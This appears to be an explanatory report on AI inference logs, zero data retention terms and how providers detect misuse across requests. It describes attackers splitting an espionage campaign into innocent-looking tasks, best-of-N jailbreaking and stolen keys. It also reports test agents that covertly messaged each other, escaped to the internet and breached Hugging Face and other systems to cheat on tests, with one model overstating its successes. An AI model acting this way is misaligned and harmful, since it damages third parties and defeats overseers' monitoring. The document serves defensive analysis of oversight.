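# Who can read AI inference logs, and what that means for detecting misuse

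## Who handles a prompt and its answer, and what zero data retention promises

Inference means running a trained AI model to get an answer, and an inference log is a stored record of that use. It may include the prompt (the text, images and files sent to the model) and the output (the model's answer), which business contracts often together call customer content. It usually also includes metadata such as the account, the time and the number of tokens, the word fragments in which models handle text. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification for how software records its activity, the model's name and the token counts are ordinary fields. Prompts and outputs are opt-in fields, with a warning that they probably contain sensitive information. One company's logs may therefore contain full conversations while another's contain only metadata.

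Providers keep logs to run features, trace faults and catch customers who use a model for fraud or hacking. For a bank or a law firm, those logs are copies of confidential material held by another company. Many such customers ask for zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual setting under which the provider does not store customer content after answering the request, subject to stated exceptions. Providers rewrote many of these terms between June and December 2026, so the terms cited below are those in force in early December unless another date is given.

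### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer at a bank types one line asking a coding agent to find out why the overdraft fee is wrong on joint accounts. A coding agent is a program that lets a model open files, run commands and edit code over many rounds. The bank bought the agent from a software company. The software company has no model of its own and calls one through a cloud host, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. A fourth company, the model developer, trained the model.

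The laptop sends much more than the line the developer typed. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* lists what one such app sends each time the model responds: the conversation so far, the contents of files the model has read, code, command output and images. If the agent has opened a test file with real customers' names and balances, the laptop sends those too, and sends them again in later rounds. The laptop may also keep a copy. As of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company's coding agent Claude Code saved session transcripts on the user's disk for 30 days by default, in plain text that anyone who could open the folder could read.

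Prompts and answers travel encrypted, but any machine that processes the text has to decrypt it first, and that machine may belong to a supplier few customers think about. OpenAI, for instance, has the network company Cloudflare decrypt requests sent to OpenAI's US and European regional addresses.

The software company comes next. Its servers hold everything in readable form, and usually have to, because they assemble the final prompt. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* explains that Cursor, which sells a coding tool, routes requests through its own servers even when customers supply their own access key for a model. The software company's suppliers can also see the data. In June 2026 Cursor's *Security* page listed nine outside services that saw customers' code, including Amazon, Cloudflare and several model providers. The page marked only Amazon's service as also storing the code, and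 Cursor said it stored none for users who had switched on privacy mode. Cursor has since moved the list to a separate portal.

Then the prompt reaches the cloud host, whose machines must hold it in readable form while the model computes an answer. The host may write both prompt and output to disk, either for safety checks or because the software company has switched on a feature that needs them, or it may write neither. Whether the model developer sees anything depends on the product, and the developer at the bank would see no difference on the screen. On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for renting out many companies' models, the model developers cannot enter the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, as of April 2026. But AWS also sells Anthropic's Claude models as "Claude Platform on AWS", and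 there Anthropic handles the data itself, according to its *API and data retention*.

If the model's first output is a request to use a tool, such as a web search for an error message, the agent sends the query to a search company. That company receives much less text than the others, but the query can still reveal a good deal. Cursor noted in June 2026 that a language model composes such queries from the user's message, the conversation history and the current file. A tool connected to an outside bug tracker might receive whole passages of code. The tool's operator can read whatever the tool receives and may store it under its own policy. The same is true of a gateway, a service that relays requests to several model providers. Zed's *AI Privacy*, written by the maker of a code editor, sorts request paths by who handles them, and both the gateway and the providers behind it apply their own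 terms. The agent then adds the tool's result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt along the same path.

Under European data-protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, the processor handles the data on the controller's instructions, and a subprocessor is a further party that the processor engages. Here the bank is the controller, the software company is its processor and the cloud host is a subprocessor. Article 28 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) governs processors. Every such arrangement needs a contract, as Thomas Helbing's *Processor (Article 4(8) GDPR)* explains, and this contract is called the data processing agreement, or DPA. The roles determine who is responsible for compliance, according to *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) from the European Data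 Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators. The GDPR's definition of "processing", reproduced in Advisera's *EU GDPR Chapter 1 Article 4*, covers any operation on personal data, automated or not, so it includes holding the names of the bank's customers in memory for two seconds before discarding them.

### Four kinds of stored data

Copies along this path exist for different reasons, and a setting that removes one kind may leave another in place.

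Abuse-monitoring logs let a provider detect and investigate breaches of its usage rules. By default, OpenAI creates them for all use of its API, which other companies' programs use to call its models. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer in some cases, and they may include prompts and responses. The EDPB's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) counts logging by monitoring systems as a privacy risk in its own right, because the logs can retain personal data that may later leak.

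Application state is content that a product feature needs, such as a saved conversation, an uploaded file, or a batch of queued jobs. It often lasts until the customer deletes it. Customers can create it without noticing. For example, one of Google's interfaces stores prompts and responses unless the programmer turns storage off, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

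When an agent repeatedly sends the same long conversation, the provider can save time by temporarily caching the intermediate numbers that the model computed from it. Google Cloud does this by default for supported models, keeping the data in memory and deleting it within 24 hours. On some models, when the memory fills up, Google Cloud moves these numbers to encrypted disk storage, where they can also stay for up to 24 hours.

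The last kind is metadata and classifier scores. A classifier is a program that rates text for signs of misuse, such as malware or fraud. A provider can keep the score after deleting the text. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content. Its stricter settings exclude customer content from the abuse-monitoring logs, but OpenAI doesn't make the same commitment for metadata.

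### Three senses of "can read"

A company may be technically able to read a prompt, its contract may permit it to, and its staff or software may actually read it. It is more common than one might expect for only some of these to be true.

Disk encryption protects data if someone steals the disk, but the company that holds the keys can still read it. Defra's *Claude Code*, guidance from the British government's environment department, tells staff that Anthropic encrypts stored data but can still read prompts and responses to provide the service. On Bedrock, Amazon's set-up gives model developers no access to prompts and responses, whatever a contract might permit.

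AWS's *Data retention* describes an older Bedrock setting that lets customers authorise Amazon to share content with the model developer. The setting still exists, and customers may still have it switched on, but Amazon currently shares nothing under it.

Of the three, what a company's staff actually look at is the hardest to establish from outside. According to the EDPB report, users of closed models depend entirely on the provider's safeguards and can hardly verify them. Published terms are good evidence of what a company is allowed to do, but they only sometimes show what it is able to do and only rarely what it has done.

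It also matters whether the reader is a person. In automated review, software scores or flags content and nobody sees it. In human review, a person reads it, usually after software has flagged it. Google Cloud, for example, allows authorised employees to assess flagged prompts. Some customers can accept automated review but not human review, and AWS lets them enforce that choice, though they lose access to the models that require human review. Automated review can still lead to human review, and a flag can also cause the provider to keep a request that it would not otherwise have stored. Cursor tells its users that model providers may run risk classifiers, and that data that triggers them may be stored for investigation despite the ZDR agreements.

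### What ZDR covers and what it leaves out

Providers word the promise differently. Anthropic does not store prompts or responses "at rest" after it returns the answer. AWS writes no request or response data to "durable storage" and shares none with the model developer. The French developer Mistral keeps inputs and outputs no longer than it needs to generate the output, according to Mistral's *Zero data retention*. All three wordings concern copies that remain after the answer, and the exclusions are considerable:

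- The provider's machines still process the text in memory, and classifiers can still score it as it passes. A model cannot answer a prompt that its host cannot decrypt.
- Caches may survive for a while. OpenAI may hold encrypted cache data on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours, even for services it lists as eligible for ZDR. Google Cloud expects customers whose rules forbid any storage on disk to turn the disk cache off themselves.
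- Features that store state usually fall outside. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and does not block a ZDR customer from submitting one; the customer simply steps outside the arrangement for that data.
- Outside tools keep what their own policies allow, and so do websites that an agent visits.
- The promise attaches to particular accounts. If the bank's developer signs in with a personal account, the session has no ZDR protection, as Anthropic's *Zero data retention* points out for Claude Code.
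- Providers reserve exceptions for legal duties and for content that their systems flag, and some withhold ZDR from certain models altogether.

The bank in the example may not have its own ZDR agreement with the model's provider, only a software supplier that has one or says it does. The Illinois ARDC, the state's regulator of lawyers, tells law firms that when an application reaches a model through an API, the application's supplier controls the retention setting, not the lawyer. The supplier's agreement also doesn't stop the supplier from keeping copies. Cursor's *Privacy and data governance* names one feature, agents that run in the cloud, that requires Cursor itself to store data.

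The regulator's guidance also warns that providers are likely to keep abuse-monitoring logs, often for 30 days, even when the model itself runs with zero retention. This conflicts with OpenAI's current definition, under which zero data retention (ZDR) removes customer content from those logs. The guidance drew on Microsoft documentation from autumn 2025, and the term "ZDR" has evidently been used in more than one sense. A customer told "we have ZDR" should still ask whether it covers the abuse-monitoring logs.

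A promise not to train on customers' data is different from a promise not to retain it. Training uses text to adjust the model, and the worry is that a bank's code or a customer's details might surface in an answer to somebody else. Retention leaves a copy that an employee might read or a court might demand. Mistral offers separate controls for the two, so customers can opt out of training without ZDR. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it still keeps logs for 30 days by default. A promise of zero retention comes closer to covering both, since a provider that kept no copy would have nothing to train on later.

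### Misuse that shows only across requests

An intruder who gets the bank developer's login could make three requests, each of which any developer might make. On Monday the intruder asks the agent how the payments service checks signatures. Two days later, the intruder asks which files record failed transfers. The following week, the intruder uses another account to ask for a script that edits those files.

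OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) that its existing ZDR-compatible checks evaluate each interaction on its own, while some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Its examples include people who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and agents that continue after a user has told them to stop. OpenAI had a reason to stress this problem because it was previewing a product meant to solve it. The limitation is still real, because a check that retains no data can't compare an interaction with earlier ones.

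Zero data retention limits misuse detection less than it first appears to. Because an agent resends the conversation with each round, a classifier that examines the latest request also examines much of what led up to it, at least until the software trims or summarises the history. The provider does lose the connection between separate sessions and between separate accounts. Metadata can restore a little of it by showing that two requests came from one account, but not what either was about.

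The bank could look for such patterns among its own staff if it kept its own copies. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. But the bank cannot see an attacker who spreads the work over accounts at several companies. The provider could see those requests together, but under ZDR it has promised not to store them. The dispute is over whether it can find this kind of misuse and still keep that promise.

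## How misuse and agent incidents are found in stored logs

Providers look for misuse mainly by scoring each request as it arrives, connecting requests over time, summarising usage in bulk, and having people investigate. Scoring works even if the provider deletes the prompt as soon as it has answered. The other three methods need some stored record, though not always the text itself.

### Four methods and the data they need

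A live classifier scores a request while the provider is handling it, and often scores the answer too. It needs the text only for that moment, and it can stop an answer before the customer gets it. But much misuse looks like ordinary work. When the intruder at the bank asks how the payments service checks signatures, any new employee might ask the same question. Blocking such questions would keep the answer from the intruder but annoy thousands of programmers.

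Correlation means examining many requests together, from one account or from several that seem to belong to the same person, over days or weeks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards.

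To correlate requests, a provider needs at least an account name, a time and a score for each one. To connect several accounts, it also needs something they share, such as a payment card, a network address or very similar wording. A short-lived fingerprint of each prompt (a code computed from its wording) might be enough for best-of-N jailbreaking. It probably would not be enough for Houze's example, because the two conversations share almost no words.

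Aggregate summaries show what customers in general are doing, and analysts look through them for anything odd. The best-known early system is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. Claude wrote a short description of each conversation that left out personal details, software grouped similar descriptions, and Claude then labelled the groups. Analysts could browse the labels without reading the conversations. Anthropic reported using Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

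A system like this needs the text when the model writes the description, so in principle a provider could delete the prompt straight afterwards. It would still be keeping a summary of what a customer wrote, which some ZDR customers would regard as a breach. Anthropic has since summarised the activity of individual accounts as well. It did this for an analysis of cyber misuse, which covered 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and it updated its classifiers in response to what it found. Because Anthropic had already caught all 832 accounts, the analysis is a better guide to known kinds of attacker than to unknown ones.

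Human investigators usually start from a lead. At Anthropic, leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Investigators work out what the account holder was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. Human investigation needs more data than any other method, and often older data. For example, if a security company finds malicious code that Claude appears to have written, investigators would want to search past outputs for that code to find the account that produced it. They can't do this if Anthropic has deleted those outputs.

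### Ten weak signs

A calculation with invented numbers shows why providers care so much about connecting requests. Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious, and a malicious account is three times as likely as an honest one to send a certain kind of suspicious request, such as a question about switching off a security log. By Bayes' rule, each such request triples the odds that the account is malicious.

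One request raises the odds that a customer is an attacker from 1:100,000 to 3:100,000, so a provider that banned everyone who sent one would ban about 33,000 honest customers for each attacker. Ten independent requests multiply the odds by 3 to the tenth power, raising them to about 59,049:100,000, which is a probability of about 37%.

| Suspicious requests from one account | Odds that it is malicious | Probability |
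| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 3 to 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 243 to 100,000 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 100,000 | 37% |
| 12 | 531,441 to 100,000 | 84% |

A check that considers each request on its own never goes beyond the second row. The same is true if an attacker spreads the ten requests over ten accounts, unless the provider can tell that the accounts are linked.

The calculation overstates the value of correlating requests in two ways. First, it treats the requests as independent, which they rarely are. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, might send all ten for the same innocent reason, and then the tenth adds very little evidence to the first. Second, it leaves out the account's ordinary requests. If 1% of an honest account's requests are suspicious and 3% of a malicious one's are, then ten suspicious requests among a thousand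 match the rate expected of an honest account, and the odds that the account is malicious should fall.

A provider could do this arithmetic without keeping the text. It could store one number per account, triple it whenever the classifier finds a suspicious request, lower it slightly for each ordinary one, and delete every prompt. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on September 1, 2026, argues that effective detection "requires storing data for a meaningful period of time". That is right about data in general, but a running score is also data, and it may be enough to detect most misuse that a classifier already recognises.

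The score is much less useful for finding misuse that nobody recognised at the time. Suppose that defenders learn in October that attackers have been sending a harmless-looking request about printer settings since August. The classifier used in August gave that request no weight, so the stored scores don't reflect it. A provider that kept the text can run a new classifier over it and find the accounts within a day or so, but one that kept only scores can detect the request only from October onward.

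A score also can't show that two requests were about the same file, or that the second used the answer to the first. At 37%, more than six in ten flagged accounts are honest. A flag is still reason enough for a person to review the account, but under a score-only system the reviewer would see only the number. The provider could ask the customer for its own copy of the requests, if it kept one, but that only helps if the customer isn't the attacker.

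### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the best-documented case of misuse split into innocent-looking pieces, which it disclosed that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

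The attackers had written software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Their software kept track of the overall plan across sessions, so a classifier that examined one session would have had only part of the plan.

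Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack but does not say which system flagged it. The company had the transcripts, and its investigators spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying victims. They used Claude extensively to read and analyze the data.

Anthropic could probably have first flagged the group without stored content. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests at several per second, far faster than a person could type them. Anthropic also noticed that much more data went into the model than text came out, which it took as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information. Request times and token counts are enough to detect both patterns. But many legitimate coding agents also work fast and read a lot, so with metadata alone Anthropic would have had a long list of customers to rule out.

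The rest of the investigation is much harder to imagine without text. Anthropic can't warn a company about an attack without knowing which company is the target, and that information was in the prompts and outputs. Claude had also claimed some successes that weren't real, including log-in details that didn't work, so investigators had to check its claims before counting the break-ins.

### Stolen keys, shared accounts and office paperwork

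The cases in the 2026 threat reports depend on stored text to very different degrees. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. During several break-ins, they stole victims' API keys, which programs use like passwords to access AI services. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

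Traffic sent with a stolen key appears to the provider to come from a paying customer in good standing. Anthropic describes what the criminals did with the key, which implies that it held records of their activity, but it does not say what first exposed them. The key's real owner might have spotted the misuse sooner in its own logs or on its bill.

Stolen keys are also the kind of misuse a provider can best detect without reading any text. A thief usually connects from new addresses, at odd hours and with different software, and card companies have long caught thieves by such signs without knowing what they bought. Anthropic argues that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. That is a good argument for keeping metadata but a weaker one for keeping prompts, which matter more afterwards, when investigators need to find out whom the thief attacked.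 In another case in the September report, on a Russian espionage group, Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations from the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, which it could not have done from token counts.

Anthropic also accused several Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means collecting one model's answers to train another. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports its allegation that one of them, Moonshot, relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, too few for a per-account limit to catch. A provider might link such accounts through payment records, network records or similarities between their requests. Only the last method requires access to the content of the requests.

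Anthropic said some of the relayed requests contained sensitive data, including, in one case, working credentials tied to a Russian defence agency. It also said Moonshot had passed its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its model Kimi. If so, Anthropic held text from people who did not know they were using Claude, and its staff or software had examined some of it.

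OpenAI's threat reports in 2026 dealt largely with influence operations, in which people hide who they are to sway public opinion. The accounts were on ChatGPT, whose consumer plans have never had zero data retention, so OpenAI probably stored the conversations routinely. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that generated social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. Any one of those comments could pass for an ordinary political opinion. The covert campaign broke the rules, and a check on one request at a time would almost certainly miss it.

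On October 8, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced bans on two more groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. They mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

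A classifier trained to find propaganda would have had little to score here. The operators' use of VPNs, which hide a user's location, was a clue in the metadata, but millions of honest people use them too. The incriminating evidence was office paperwork, and a person or a program had to read it to see what it was about. Of the 2026 misuse cases, this one would probably have been the hardest to solve with scores alone.

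Leads can also come from outside the logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led the company to a much larger Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank in Israel. When an investigation starts with public posts, stored conversations help the provider trace a post to an account. However long the provider keeps them, those conversations won't necessarily reveal the whole operation, because attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) points out.

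### Agents that attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. No customer had asked for the attacks, and the transcripts belonged to the companies that ran the tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case that began in May, when agents in training found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service for downloading software. They later found a way to reach the internet through it. In July, agents taking a hacking test used this route to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. On July 19, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual use of credentials, and investigators connected this to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI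 disclosed the incident on July 21.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both noticed that something was wrong in July without needing inference logs. OpenAI's alert came from its cybersecurity monitoring. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events before it knew which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Ordinary security records can show what an agent did to a computer, regardless of who holds the prompts.

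The transcripts were more useful for working out why the agents had behaved this way, which OpenAI could not have learned from a list of connections and log-ins. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents had kept trying increasingly risky methods on problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to an earlier training run that had rewarded similar cheating.

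OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the board and decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Longer retention would not have changed that decision, because OpenAI already had the information and did not understand what it meant.

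Afterwards OpenAI tested what its transcript monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have done. They had not been running on the tests in question. OpenAI concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. The monitors also work live, on text that the provider could delete soon afterwards, but OpenAI could run this experiment only because it still had the old transcripts.

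Anthropic's case is the strongest argument for being able to search old traffic. On July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet when it should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. In each incident, Claude had got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up at an outside testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

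Nobody had noticed the intrusions at the time, including the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. The models had been running without the usual classifiers and monitoring, so there were no scores to review. Anthropic knew what to look for only because another company had just described something similar. Stored text works in this situation, where a running score fails, because it can be searched once investigators know what to look for.

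The earliest incidents dated from April. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, which is how long it now keeps customers' prompts to its strongest models, the July search would have reached back only to late June and missed those incidents. Thirty days is long enough to connect an attacker's requests over a few weeks, but it can be far too short for a threat that takes months to discover.

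Network logs, as well as text, could have exposed these incidents, because a machine that is supposed to be sealed off should not contact the internet at all. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed those logs more thoroughly. It also lists real-time monitoring among the measures that would have helped surface the problem sooner.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems.

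Unlike customer traffic, a company's own test transcripts can be kept for years without breaking a promise to anyone. The incidents are therefore a strong reason for a company to keep records of its own agents, but a weaker reason to keep records of a bank's. If the bank's coding agent did something wrong under zero data retention, the bank might have the only transcript, perhaps in a folder on the programmer's laptop.

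### Evidence from interested parties

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide what to publish. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report are not typical misuse and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A deeper bias is that investigators who search stored logs find only attacks that left traces there. Threat reports would not include an attack that succeeded under zero data retention because nobody connected its parts, or one that a live classifier stopped at the first request.

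Both companies also had a policy to defend or a product to sell. Anthropic began requiring data retention for its strongest models in June 2026, and in August OpenAI previewed a rival system that it says can connect requests without its staff seeing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders had no way to check that claim at the time.

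Still, there are reasons to take the basic point seriously. Axios reported that Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", and companies don't usually risk losing customers without a reason. OpenAI promises customers zero retention, but it also acknowledges that single-request checks have limits. The two companies disagree mainly about who has to be able to read the text.

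The published cases don't compare detection with and without retention. OpenAI's replay of its monitors comes nearest, but it varied whether the monitors were running, not how long the company kept the text. A provider could run a better test on accounts it has already banned, such as the 832 in Anthropic's analysis. It would give one team only live classifier scores, a second team scores and metadata over time, and a third the full text for 30 days, then count how many of the accounts each team found and how late it found them. The test would also need to include honest accounts, to measure false alarms. It couldn't measure how well each team would detect attackers whom nobody has ever caught, but it would give banks and law firms some idea of how much security they gain by letting a provider keep their prompts.

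## OpenAI: monitoring logs, exemptions and Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's default API terms let it keep a business's prompts for a month. The business can apply for an exemption, which OpenAI can later withdraw for particular models. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also been rolling out Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it designed to find misuse across many requests without any employee reading them. These arrangements cover OpenAI's own API. PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and customers who use OpenAI's models through Amazon are subject to Amazon's arrangements.

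### The default and five alternatives

OpenAI may keep its default abuse-monitoring logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it, or if longer retention is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or anyone else from harm. The exception for harm is broad and presumably covers an investigation still running after 30 days, but OpenAI itself decides whether longer retention is necessary. Its staff can evidently review these logs, since OpenAI advertises the absence of staff review as a benefit of ZDR.

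Customers need OpenAI's approval for an exemption and must accept extra requirements. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* limits the choice of retention period to "qualifying organizations".

Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR both keep customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring changes nothing else, so features that need to store content still do, while ZDR also switches off some of that storage. For example, OpenAI's Responses interface, through which programs send prompts, normally stores each response for at least 30 days so that the program can retrieve it later. Under ZDR, OpenAI ignores any instruction to store the response. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, it stores ordinary responses unless the programmer has turned storage off, so a company with an exemption from the monitoring logs could still have its responses kept on OpenAI's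 servers for at least 30 days.

In either case, OpenAI's software scores requests as they pass through. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers, added with GPT-5, that look for hazardous information and can stop an answer. Customers can also attach a safety identifier to each request, a label such as "user_123456" for one of their own users. This label could help OpenAI connect one person's requests without keeping the text.

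The other three settings involve storing some content. ZDR with PSP puts encrypted records in cloud storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's software can review them. Private Retention with PSP, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off, puts encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's notes on one interface indicate that these logs may include flagged content and a sample of other requests. OpenAI rules out human review of these logs unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules, and its staff may read it. Content that the classifiers do not flag stays under the customer's existing setting.

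| Setting | Content kept for safety monitoring | Who at OpenAI may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Prompts and answers, at OpenAI, for up to 30 days or longer | Software and staff |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | Software, while it handles the request |
| ZDR | None | Software, while it handles the request |
| ZDR with PSP | Flagged and sampled requests, in the customer's storage, for 30 days | Software |
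| Private Retention with PSP | Flagged and sampled requests, at OpenAI | Software, and staff only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Flagged requests, at OpenAI | Software and staff |

The table leaves out images that OpenAI's scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review even for ZDR customers.

In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store content under encryption keys that the customer controls. In its current terms for Private Retention, OpenAI promises encryption but does not specify who controls the key. The exception for legally required human review suggests that someone can decrypt the logs, and customers should ask who can do this.

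An administrator can choose ZDR for a whole organisation and then switch it off for a single project, so a software company that says it has ZDR may not have it on the project that handles a bank's code. OpenAI provides a command that looks up a project's current retention setting, and the bank could ask to see the result as proof.

OpenAI takes its definition of customer content from each customer's services agreement. Its promises about content do not cover account details, usage statistics or billing information, which it treats as "system data". A customer subject to the GDPR should check that its data processing agreement with OpenAI describes the setting it uses.

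### What a ZDR customer can still leave behind

An endpoint is an address to which a program sends one kind of request. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed 13 endpoints as eligible for ZDR, including Responses. Several others store content even when the customer has ZDR:

- Files keeps an uploaded document until the customer deletes it or an expiry date that the customer chose arrives.
- Batches, which runs large jobs in a queue, keeps their data until the customer deletes it.
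- Conversations does the same with saved dialogues.
- Assistants keeps its data indefinitely unless the customer deletes it, and OpenAI then takes another 30 days to remove it from its servers.

Suppose the bank's coding agent uploads the test file with real customers' balances to OpenAI's Files endpoint, so the model can use it again next week. OpenAI would keep the file but discard the prompt that refers to it. The programmer at the bank would have no reason to notice, because the software company chose the endpoint.

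Even eligible endpoints sometimes write data to disk. If a program runs a long task in the background through the Responses endpoint, OpenAI stores the result for roughly ten minutes so the program can collect it.

### How OpenAI can withdraw an exemption

Two clauses let OpenAI change a customer's existing exemption. In the Private Retention terms, OpenAI reserves "the right to make models ineligible for Zero Data Retention". It can do this for individual customers after notifying them in writing, and the clause also covers Modified Abuse Monitoring. The Safety Retention terms contain the same right, but OpenAI may use it only "if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity".

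The condition makes sense because Safety Retention exposes text to OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI decides whether the condition is met, and it can move a customer to Private Retention without stating a reason. Neither clause sets a minimum notice period. Both apply model by model, so a bank might keep ZDR on an older model but lose it on the newest one, which its programmers probably prefer.

Losing the exemption would also limit which endpoints the customer can use. Only three endpoints, none of them for voice or image generation, support Private Retention and Safety Retention, while 13 support ZDR. OpenAI also requires customers who want their content stored in Europe to have one of these special settings, and any of them qualifies. In Japan and Australia, it accepts only ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, so a customer there that lost both for a model might also lose local storage for that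 model.

In its August announcement, OpenAI contrasted PSP with other providers' policies requiring customers to let them retain sensitive content. Private Retention is a milder version of the same requirement. Many businesses may accept it, since no employee should normally read the logs, but OpenAI still stores the text, and a customer that had promised its own clients zero retention would have trouble keeping that promise. OpenAI sends the written notice to its customer, which in the bank's case is the software company. The bank would learn of the change only if the software company passed the notice on.

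### Private Safety Processing, step by step

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19, 2026 and began a phased rollout to API customers on September 22. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, summarises the technical steps in OpenAI's developer guide.

The customer first sets up storage with Amazon or Microsoft, with deletion rules that don't delete PSP's records for 30 days. When a request arrives, OpenAI's model answers it as usual and a classifier scores it. If the classifier refers the request for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, PSP encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to the customer's storage. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the record.

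OpenAI's software then examines related interactions together. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives a signal with the category and severity of the suspected activity, and can use that signal to decide on enforcement. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's programming reference includes a command that retrieves an alert by its ID and returns the time, an error type and several other fields.

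The customer has to investigate using information in its own systems. It can appeal by sending OpenAI whatever it thinks will explain the activity, and OpenAI staff see content only if the customer chooses to share it. A penetration tester who triggers an alert could clear it up by sending the contract for the job, but a law firm might have to reveal a client's confidential documents to prove it had done nothing wrong. If the firm refuses, OpenAI has to decide based only on the alert's category and severity.

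According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt an encrypted record if the customer has switched on its own keys. This suggests that decryption then requires both parties' keys, and that OpenAI's key might be enough when the option is off. A customer who wants the stronger protection should check that the option is on.

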